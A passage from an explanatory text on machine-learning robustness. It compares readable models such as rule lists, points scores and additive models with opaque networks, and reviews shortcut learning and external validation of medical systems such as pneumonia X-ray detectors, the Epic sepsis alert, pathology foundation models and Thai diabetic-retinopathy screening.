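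Developers have a better test for a shortcut they can name. When Adebayo and colleagues needed networks that did not depend on a tag, stripes or blur, they added each signal to images and counted how often the answer changed. This test doesn't require looking inside the network, and with enough images it gives an upper limit on how often that signal changes the answer in similar cases. The result applies only to the network tested. Networks that differ only in their random seed can rely on a shortcut to different degrees, so developers have to repeat the test whenever they retrain the system.

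## Readable models compared with opaque ones

Developers can sometimes train a model that people can read in full, rather than inspect an opaque network. When the inputs are meaningful facts, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, the best readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones. In one case, people reading such a model found a dangerous fault that no held-out test would have caught. But readable models can also be brittle, and their faults remain until somebody notices them.

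### Rules, points and curves

In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld (2018) calls a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how changing one input would change the output, and can reliably adjust that response.

A short rule list easily meets this standard. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints one that predicts whether police will arrest a person within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The list looks handwritten, but a program called CORELS found it in records from Broward County, Florida, by searching for the list with the lowest value of

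(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it corrects at least one training case in a hundred.

A points score works by simple addition. One of Rudin's examples gives a released prisoner a point for having at least two prior arrests and a point for being 18 to 24, and subtracts a point for being 40 or older. Two other items concern past arrests. A 20-year-old with two prior arrests typically scores 2, which corresponds to a 73% risk of arrest within three years.

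An additive model replaces the points with curves. If p is the predicted probability, then

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ).

Here β₀ is a baseline, and each curve f turns one input into an amount that raises or lowers the risk. Some versions add a few terms for pairs of inputs, which developers can display as coloured grids.

In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, published a model of this kind for predicting death from pneumonia. Take an invented patient who is 82 and has a fever of 42 °C and a history of asthma:

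| Term | Amount |
|---|---|
| Baseline (a risk of about 10%) | −2.2 |
| Age 82 | +0.2 |
| Fever above 41.5 °C | +1.0 |
| Asthma | −0.3 |
| All other terms | 0 |
| Total | −1.3 |

The amount for asthma and the zero for all other terms are invented, and the rest are approximate values from the model. The predicted risk of death is 1/(1 + e^1.3), or 21%. Without asthma, the total would be −1.0 and the risk 27%. Asthma also lowered the predicted risk in the real model.

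### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of records they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an additive model that uses straight lines instead of curves. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

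The project also tested a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A system that used the pattern to decide whom to treat at home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that lowered their death rate.

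A held-out test could not have exposed the fault, because the asthmatic patients in the test set had received the same intensive care. Using the system would itself have caused a concept shift.

The team decided that the networks were too risky for patients and chose logistic regression. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern, but correcting it only required changing one weight. Caruana and colleagues explain that the team could have fixed the asthma problem in the networks too, for example by removing the asthma input, but was worried about similar faults that nobody had found. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

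Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive models on 9,847 patients from the project and tested them on another 4,352. They also predicted which patients of a large hospital would return within 30 days, using nearly 4,000 facts about each patient. The AUCs were:

| Model | Readable? | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
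| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The table doesn't include neural networks. In the original project, they beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia records, which would put them at roughly 0.86, level with the best additive model.

The additive model also learned that asthma lowers the risk. Its developers could delete that term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. For the invented patient, deleting it raises the predicted risk from 21% to 27%, and changing it to +0.3 raises the risk to 33%. The records contain too little information about asthmatic patients who went without intensive care to show which is right, so doctors have to supply the new value. The repaired model should score slightly worse on the held-out test, where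 asthma is still associated with survival. Giving up that accuracy on familiar cases for safety when care changes would be a real trade-off, though probably a small one. Another repair, which Weld suggests, is to add the missing information, such as whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient, and retrain the model.

Caruana and colleagues write of the asthma pattern that "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too", but they inferred this without testing it. The inference is good, because the networks trained on the same kind of records and would have lost accuracy by ignoring a real pattern. Still, a network can combine asthma with other inputs, so the effect might have appeared in only some patients. Developers could have tested for it by changing the asthma entries, as with a hospital tag on an X-ray, but only once they suspected asthma, and here the suspicion came from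 a readable rule. Even developers who intend to use an opaque model therefore have a reason to train a readable one on the same data and look for patterns that make no medical sense.

### How often does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. Her claim is mainly about high-stakes decisions based on structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts. She argues that complex and simple methods usually perform about equally well on such data once developers have prepared it properly.

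The three-rule list for predicting arrests was about as accurate on the Broward County data as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 items and that US courts consult in bail and parole decisions. This is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS but weak evidence about complex models in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it.

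Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some of them from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models they found were simple. In a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports no difference in performance between the readable models and the black boxes.

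Rudin also argues that readable models should often match opaque ones in accuracy, because a finite dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. If there are enough of them, at least one is probably readable. The same underspecification made copies of one network behave differently on distorted images. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that an accurate, readable model exists for any particular task. It also concerns accuracy on familiar data, so the readable model may not be the robust one.

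Opaque models are sometimes more accurate than readable ones. In the 1990s project, the opaque model scored much higher than logistic regression (0.86 against 0.77), although a better readable model, such as an additive model with curves, might have closed some of the gap. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes an insurance company that chose a set of rules over a more accurate neural network, both built by an IBM researcher.

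Small models also give staff fewer chances to make data-entry mistakes. If staff get each item wrong 1% of the time, a form with 130 items has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a form with three items.

### The argument from aspirin

Caruana (2017) told an audience that even a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, would not be safe to use unless an expert could understand and edit it first.

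Critics reply that medicine has never met this standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium for decades without knowing why it steadies mood. Treatments with convincing explanations have sometimes done great harm. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because of a plausible theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, and only clinical trials showed that it was wrong. These critics argue that regulators should test an AI system on a specific task, approve it for that task alone, and prefer the most accurate option, since a less accurate one means more missed diagnoses.

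The critics also read the asthma case differently. They argue that the model was right about who dies under standard care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to predict who would be safe without that care. They add that readable models may encourage such mistakes, because people who understand a correlation are tempted to treat it as a cause.

Defenders of readable models answer that patients benefit only if doctors use the output well, so a slightly less accurate model that doctors understand might save more lives. This may be true, but finding out requires trials that measure patient outcomes.

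### When conditions change after testing

The aspirin argument is weakest when conditions change, because a test covers only the conditions in which it took place. Nautilus describes a circuit that Adrian Thompson of Sussex University produced in 1996 with software that rearranged components over thousands of rounds. The circuit told two audio tones apart almost perfectly. Some of its components had no connection to the rest, yet it failed without them, because it relied on faint electromagnetic interference. It also failed when Thompson copied the layout to other components or changed the room temperature. An engineer could have predicted these failures by knowing how the circuit worked, but not from its test results alone.

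In the asthma case, a trial in which the system's advice decided who went home might have exposed the fault, and the critics ask for trials in realistic use. But trials are poor at finding faults that affect small groups. Suppose a trial has 1,000 patients, ten of them pregnant, and treating those ten at home doubles their risk of death from 10% to 20%. There would be about one extra death, too few to distinguish from chance. A doctor who saw that the model's pregnancy term lowered the predicted risk could question it before the trial began.

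Reading a model to find errors works only if the reader knows roughly what each term should look like. The additive model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason as with asthma, and the team in the 1990s had not recognised either problem. Reading a model also doesn't show how the world will change. Even a readable checklist of the COVID-19 symptoms of 2020 would have worked less well on later variants.

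### Images and sound

The case for readable models is much weaker for images and sound. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters for such data, because the inputs are raw pixels or sound files rather than meaningful facts. A rule list about the brightness of individual pixels would be neither accurate nor informative.

Rudin's alternative is a network that compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images, called prototypes. To identify a clay-colored sparrow, for example, it compares the bird's head, throat and feathers with those of sparrows it has seen, then adds up the weighted similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are derived from.

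Only the last step is readable, however. A user can see that the network matched two patches, but not why it counts them as alike, because the network learned its own measure of similarity. Such a display might well reveal that a network identifies horses by a tag in the corner, but it would be less useful if the shortcut were a slight blur. So for X-rays and photographs, developers still depend heavily on testing, including tests on changed images.

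### A one-line rule against learned controllers

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, compared a simple rule with neural networks under changing conditions. They simulated an online service that runs on 1 to 10 copies of a program. Extra copies cost money, but with too few the service becomes slow or unreliable and breaks its agreed limits. Every 15 seconds, the rule sets

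new number of copies = current number × (processor load ÷ 70%), rounded up.

With four copies at 90% load, this gives 5.14, so the service goes to six.

The learned controllers were networks trained by trial and error on traffic that drifted up and down at random. The researchers then ran them on five other traffic patterns without retraining. The table gives the average number of times the rule and two of the six learned controllers, known by their training methods PPO and SAC, broke the limits:

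| Traffic | Rule | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random drift (used in training) | 10.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| Constant, cyclical or steadily rising | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeated bursts | 30.0 | 13.7 | 8.1 |
| One sudden surge | 15.0 | 19.1 | 18.9 |

The rule isn't trained on any traffic pattern, but it still did worse on bursts, contrary to Zhang and colleagues' claim that it suffers no penalty when traffic changes. It broke the limits almost three times as often on bursts as on random drift, while PPO did hardly any worse on bursts than in training. The rule reacts only after the load has risen, so it has too few copies when a burst arrives. Anyone who reads the formula can foresee this failure, which is a real advantage, though it doesn't make the rule more robust.

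On the single surge, the rule broke the limits least often, although the paper's abstract states the opposite. The learned controllers varied so much between training runs that this difference means little.

The rule was also cheaper. On bursts, PPO cost 24% more and SAC 48% more. A rule with a target of 50% instead of 70% would keep more spare copies and would probably break fewer limits, so any advantage of the learned controllers may come only from paying for more capacity. A fair test would compare them with a rule that costs the same. The counts also need caution, because the paper defines them as numbers of steps, but some counts for other controllers exceed the 240 steps in a run.

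Some of the learned controllers failed completely. One of the six kept a single copy running regardless of traffic in all five of its training runs. This was very cheap, but it broke the limits hundreds of times under most kinds of traffic.

### Brittle and misread

Readable models trained on data can depend on accidents of that data, just as networks do. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, which meant nobody had measured it or staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The additive model's curve still covers that range, so if a hospital entered a real heart rate of 80, the model would use a part of the curve based on no patients. Caruana and colleagues discovered this because the curve looked odd.

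Correlated inputs cause a less visible problem. Suppose two blood tests, A and B, always agree in the training records. A model that adds 2 points for a positive A and ignores B is as accurate on those records as one that uses B the same way and ignores A. In a hospital that runs only test A, the first model adds 2 points for an infected patient and the second adds none. Rudin acknowledges that linear models can be unstable in this way, and that a small change in the data can produce a completely different decision tree. She regards this as an advantage because experts can choose among equally accurate models, but the choice helps only if they know which model will stay accurate elsewhere.

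People can also misjudge a model they can read. The model for predicting returns to hospital has over 4,000 terms, far too many to check, so Caruana and colleagues show only the six that add most to a patient's risk. Weld cites psychological research in which people thought a claim more likely to be true after seeing an explanation for it, and preferred simple explanations even when complicated ones were more probable. People may therefore trust a readable model more than its accuracy justifies.

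Even experts can interpret the same curve differently. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death drops for patients over 100. Weld suggests that doctors may treat people more aggressively once they reach that age. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the drop isn't real, because the data included very few patients over 95.

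## Medical systems tested in new hospitals

External validation means testing a finished system on data from a place or time not used in its development. For a medical system, this usually means another hospital's patients. Accuracy often drops there because a shortcut the system learned stops working, the patients or equipment differ, or staff can't use the system as its developers expected. But two of the best-known drops were partly due to original scores that were too high, and some systems have done well in ordinary clinics.

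### One detector, two hospitals

A detector's sensitivity is the share of sick patients for whom it raises an alarm. Its specificity is the share of healthy patients for whom it raises none, and an alarm for a healthy patient is a false alarm. Suppose a pneumonia detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% in two hospitals, and each hospital uses it on 1,000 patients:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
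|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 300 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 270 | 9 |
| Missed cases | 30 | 1 |
| False alarms | 140 | 198 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 66% | 4% |

The detector separates sick from healthy patients equally well in both places, but in hospital B staff would soon learn to ignore it. If s is the sensitivity, f the share of healthy patients who set off an alarm, and p the share of patients who are sick, the share of alarms that are right is

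sp/(sp + f(1 − p)).

This is the effect of label shift, a change in how common each answer is. The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't reveal it, because it compares the scores of sick patients with those of healthy ones, regardless of how many of each the hospital has. It also covers every possible alarm threshold, while a hospital has to pick one. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review from 2025, therefore recommends reporting sensitivity and the share of alarms that are correct at thresholds clinics would use.

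### X-rays that give away the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They fine-tuned networks on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and kept Indiana for testing. The AUCs were:

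| Training X-rays | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test from those sources, but 0.815 in Indiana. The pooled score was misleading. On the two sources separately, the network scored only 0.733 and 0.805, so it did no worse in Indiana than on either. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from NIH, so a random X-ray with pneumonia probably came from Mount Sinai and one without it probably came from NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test.

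The networks trained on one source had a more ordinary loss. The NIH network's score fell by 0.055 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network's fell by 0.085 at NIH. Both also scored a little lower in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so those differences could be due to chance. Some of the loss may also come from the labels, because the program that labelled Mount Sinai's reports counted cases as positive more readily than the labelling at the other two sources did.

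Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify where an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of new images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Technicians put a metal token in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right, and the tokens differed between hospitals, but the network hardly needed them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would not have hidden the source.

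They then varied how useful that shortcut was. Each of five training sets had 10,000 patients from each source and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the cases were divided differently between the sources:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the two training sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
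| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network with the best score on familiar cases had the worst score in Indiana, so a developer choosing by familiar score would have kept it. This is some of the most direct medical evidence that raising accuracy on familiar cases can lower it elsewhere. Because there were few Indiana cases, the size of the drop there is uncertain, and the margins of error for the best and worst Indiana scores overlap. The widening gap between familiar and new hospitals is much better established. A simple remedy, balancing the pneumonia rates, removed the gap.

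Building a system for a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a neural network identified with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, compared with 32.8%), so a system could use the make of machine to help predict it. If the hospital swapped the machines between departments, relying on that clue would make the predictions less accurate.

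### COVID-19 detectors and the limits of an external test

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such networks from similar data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Their 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and their 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly.

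The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain's Valencia region. Performance also dropped sharply when networks were trained on the Spanish images and tested on the others, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. But the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

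DeGrave and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Simpler models did no better on the new images. The researchers also made the task more like the original one by counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, but this didn't help. Heat maps highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the shoulders, so the researchers edited X-rays to test these features. In one pair of images, swapping the markers raised the predicted log odds of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

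Some shortcuts also work in other hospitals. A network can recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam came from the front or the back, in images from a new source. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a network that uses sex as a clue will keep part of its accuracy at the new hospital. A good external result therefore does not prove that a system detects disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of their networks' performance. This is plausible, since half of that performance disappeared and shortcuts may explain part of the rest, but they did not measure the share directly.

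Zech and colleagues describe a related problem. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube to treat it. A network that detects the tube instead of the collapsed lung could score well at many hospitals and still miss patients in an emergency department who have not yet been treated. External validation would catch this only if the test included untreated patients.

Developers can check a collection of X-rays for some shortcuts before they train a diagnostic model on it. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each respond to one known image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, the property is a potential shortcut. The test found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but neither in three collections that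 medical professionals had assembled. The test can't rule out shortcuts that nobody has built a detector for.

According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), a systematic review a year into the pandemic found no COVID-19 radiology models ready for clinical use. The paper describes shortcut learning as a major reason and proposes checking images automatically before training and sending suspicious ones to a person.

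### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use records software from Epic Systems, which also sells a model that computes a sepsis risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version, a logistic regression that people could have read if Epic had not kept it proprietary.

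Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Per 1,000 stays, the figures in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* work out as follows:

- 66 patients had sepsis;
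- the system raised alerts for 181 patients, 22 of them correctly;
- it missed 44 patients with sepsis.

The alerts were even less useful than this suggests, because doctors had already recognised many of the cases. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the system identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

Only part of the difference in AUC can be attributed to the new hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic relied on billing codes and treated sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and did not credit the system for scores that came after treatment began.

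The timing matters because the first version used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2 pm, the order raises the score at 2:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 5 pm. The increase only reflects what the doctor already suspected, but a test that includes every score before 5 pm would count it as almost three hours' warning. A test that only includes scores from before 2 pm would not count it.

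*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the first version's AUC in other external tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The definition does not fully explain this variation, because the AUC also varied widely when researchers applied one definition at several sites.

That comparison comes from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested both versions of the alert on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The second version, which Epic released in 2022, did better at all four. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of logistic regression. Its developers also trained it to predict a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance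 of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), and each health system had tuned it on its own past patients. Because the second version combined all these changes, the comparison cannot show which of them helped.

For the second version, the researchers set the alarm threshold at each site so that sensitivity was 60%:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
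| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Share of alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC and specificity, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The thresholds differed greatly, even after local tuning. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

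Differences between patients probably explain much of the variation in AUC. The model did better at sites where more patients already had sepsis when they arrived, and those cases are usually easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a long stay. Michigan and Oregon were specialist centres with more complicated patients, while the other two systems included community or safety-net hospitals.

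Performance also depended on how quickly a hospital got blood count results, because the second version is unreliable without them during a patient's first hour. The study therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. They made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory but 30.1% at Michigan. Since the 60% sensitivity applies only to the remaining cases, Michigan's alert caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

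Staff still have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the total but doesn't make an alert more likely to be right. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### Stains, scanners and pathology models

To examine tissue for cancer, a laboratory cuts it into thin slices, stains them with dyes and scans them. Laboratories use different dyes and scanners. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows examples in which one hospital's images are much more purple than another's images of the same kinds of tissue.

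Many developers now start from a pathology foundation model, a large network pretrained on tissue images from many sources. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and developers train a small classifier on those lists for their own task. If broad pretraining made the lists less sensitive to differences in stain and scanner, every classifier built on the network would benefit. But *HERO* (2026) warns that any information in the lists about which hospital an image came from is also passed to every classifier.

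They do record it, according to de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. The three researchers ran ten public models on 2,000 small images of five cancer types from five sources. For each image, they found the 50 others with the most similar lists of numbers, then computed a robustness index over the whole collection:

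(neighbours with the same cancer type) ÷ (neighbours from the same hospital).

If the average image has 30 neighbours with the same cancer type and 40 from the same hospital, the index is 0.75. Virchow2 was the only model to score above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, below the older Phikon's 0.84, so newer models were not always more robust. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's numbers identified the hospital correctly 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0% of the time.

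Information about the hospital contributed to classification mistakes. De Jong and colleagues classified each image by copying the majority label of its nearest neighbours. When the result was wrong, they checked which hospitals the misleading neighbours came from. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same hospital as the image, compared with about 20% expected if the hospital had no influence.

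Models that were better at identifying cancer types also tended to be better at identifying hospitals. This may only mean that better models capture more information of every kind. But not every hospital supplied every cancer type, so recognising the hospital could also have helped with the diagnosis. Testing the classifier on hospitals absent from its training data would show how much of its accuracy depends on recognising the hospital.

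A later analysis by Kömen and colleagues, summarised in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), found that none of 20 models was fully robust. Standardising the colours and then correcting the models' numbers for differences between hospitals did not eliminate the drops in accuracy. Models with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69). However, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a study that scanned identical slides on different devices and found that neither model size nor the scale of pretraining reliably predicted robustness. The AUC stayed largely stable across scanners, but calibration shifted. A patient's predicted risk could therefore change with the scanner even though the ranking of patients barely changed, which matters if doctors treat everyone above a fixed risk.

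More targeted training looks promising. "Contrastive fine-tuning" uses images of the same spot of tissue under several stains and scanners, and trains the model to give them similar numbers. This improved both the models' robustness and their performance on later tasks, so there was no trade-off between the two here. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tunes ten models and measures their robustness on tissue from 34 medical centres. But such evaluations mostly use small image tiles. According to "HERO", the field still lacks robustness tests on whole slides, with real predictions about patients at different institutions.

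### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy could not grade many photographs in Thailand. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used it. Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and results could take ten weeks. The system could in principle give a result in ten minutes.

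In practice, Google's system rejected more than a fifth of the images, as *MIT Technology Review* reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Its developers had trained it on high-quality photographs and set it to reject poor ones, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

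None of this shows that the system misread the images it accepted. Rejecting a dark photograph is safer than guessing. A lower quality threshold would have meant fewer wasted journeys but probably more wrong grades. The right threshold depends on how far away the specialist is, which a developer can't learn from photographs alone.

An earlier evaluation could not have revealed the problem. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested an algorithm on 25,326 gradable images from Thailand's national screening programme. Because the test left out ungradable images, it could measure the algorithm's accuracy on the rest but not how many patients would go home without a result.

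A test of accuracy on patients as they arrived was more encouraging. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, used a Google-funded system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Retina specialists checked every image, and other specialists settled the correct grades. For disease that threatened sight, the results were:

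| | System | Specialists who checked the images |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Share of positive results that were right | 79.2% | 75.6% |

A system can match specialists in ordinary clinics and still be awkward to use there. The sites referred 31.5% of the patients to a specialist, including those with ungradable images or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease. The study excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph at all.

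### What each kind of trial can show

Retrospective studies use existing records. They are cheap, can be very large, and allow experiments that would be impossible with patients in a clinic, such as changing the pneumonia rate at one hospital. But they usually include only the images and test results that somebody managed to collect, and no doctor acts on the system's answers.

In a prospective study, the system runs on new patients as they arrive, so dark rooms and late blood tests affect the result. But if staff see its answers, the system can influence the data used to score it. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can therefore help cause the patient to be counted as having sepsis, which makes the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had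 not changed after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

Neither kind of study shows whether the systems help patients. Wong and colleagues did not measure the alert's effect on deaths, and the Thai study had no comparison group of clinics without the system. To find out, researchers need a trial that assigns patients or clinics at random.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI support in breast screening. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening, in which a program scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scored mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms was almost the same.

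The mammography and eye-screening systems both had a narrow task with fairly standard images, and in both studies specialists still looked at every patient's images, so they could catch the program's mistakes before those affected treatment. These features may explain the good results, but two successes are too few to tell which mattered. The Swedish study tested radiologists working with a program in one country's screening system, so it does not show how well the program would work alone or with another country's equipment.

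### Local tests and later updates

Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the sepsis alert on its own patients, and note that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without doing so. A local test covers the hospital's patients, machines and habits together, even if no one can say which would cause trouble. It also gives the hospital the figures it needs to choose an alert threshold.

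Finding enough cases to test a detector is difficult. With 39 pneumonia patients, as in the Indiana data, a detector that catches 35 has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 97%. If 1% of X-rays show pneumonia, collecting 39 cases takes about 3,900 X-rays, and someone has to establish the correct diagnosis for each X-ray. Small hospitals may have to pool their results, but they would also need to report each hospital separately, because a pooled AUC can be badly misleading, as the 0.931 for NIH and Mount Sinai was.

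A test result also goes out of date when the hospital buys a new scanner or the developer changes the model. Local tuning adds to the problem, because each hospital then has a slightly different system, and a good result at Emory is weak evidence about the version in Michigan. Regulators have had to adapt. In 2020, the American and European rules focused mainly on accuracy and did not explicitly require that a system improve patients' health. The US Food and Drug Administration has since let manufacturers submit a plan that describes future changes to a model, how they will be tested and what risks they carry. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. This makes it easier to repair a system that has become less accurate, but only if someone notices the decline.

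## Driverless cars in conditions they were not prepared for

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her 20 feet. Both cars logged what their software detected and predicted, so investigators could reconstruct the failures to a fraction of a second. Trained networks probably contributed to both failures, but so did hand-written rules, which engineers could find and change.

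### How the software divides the work

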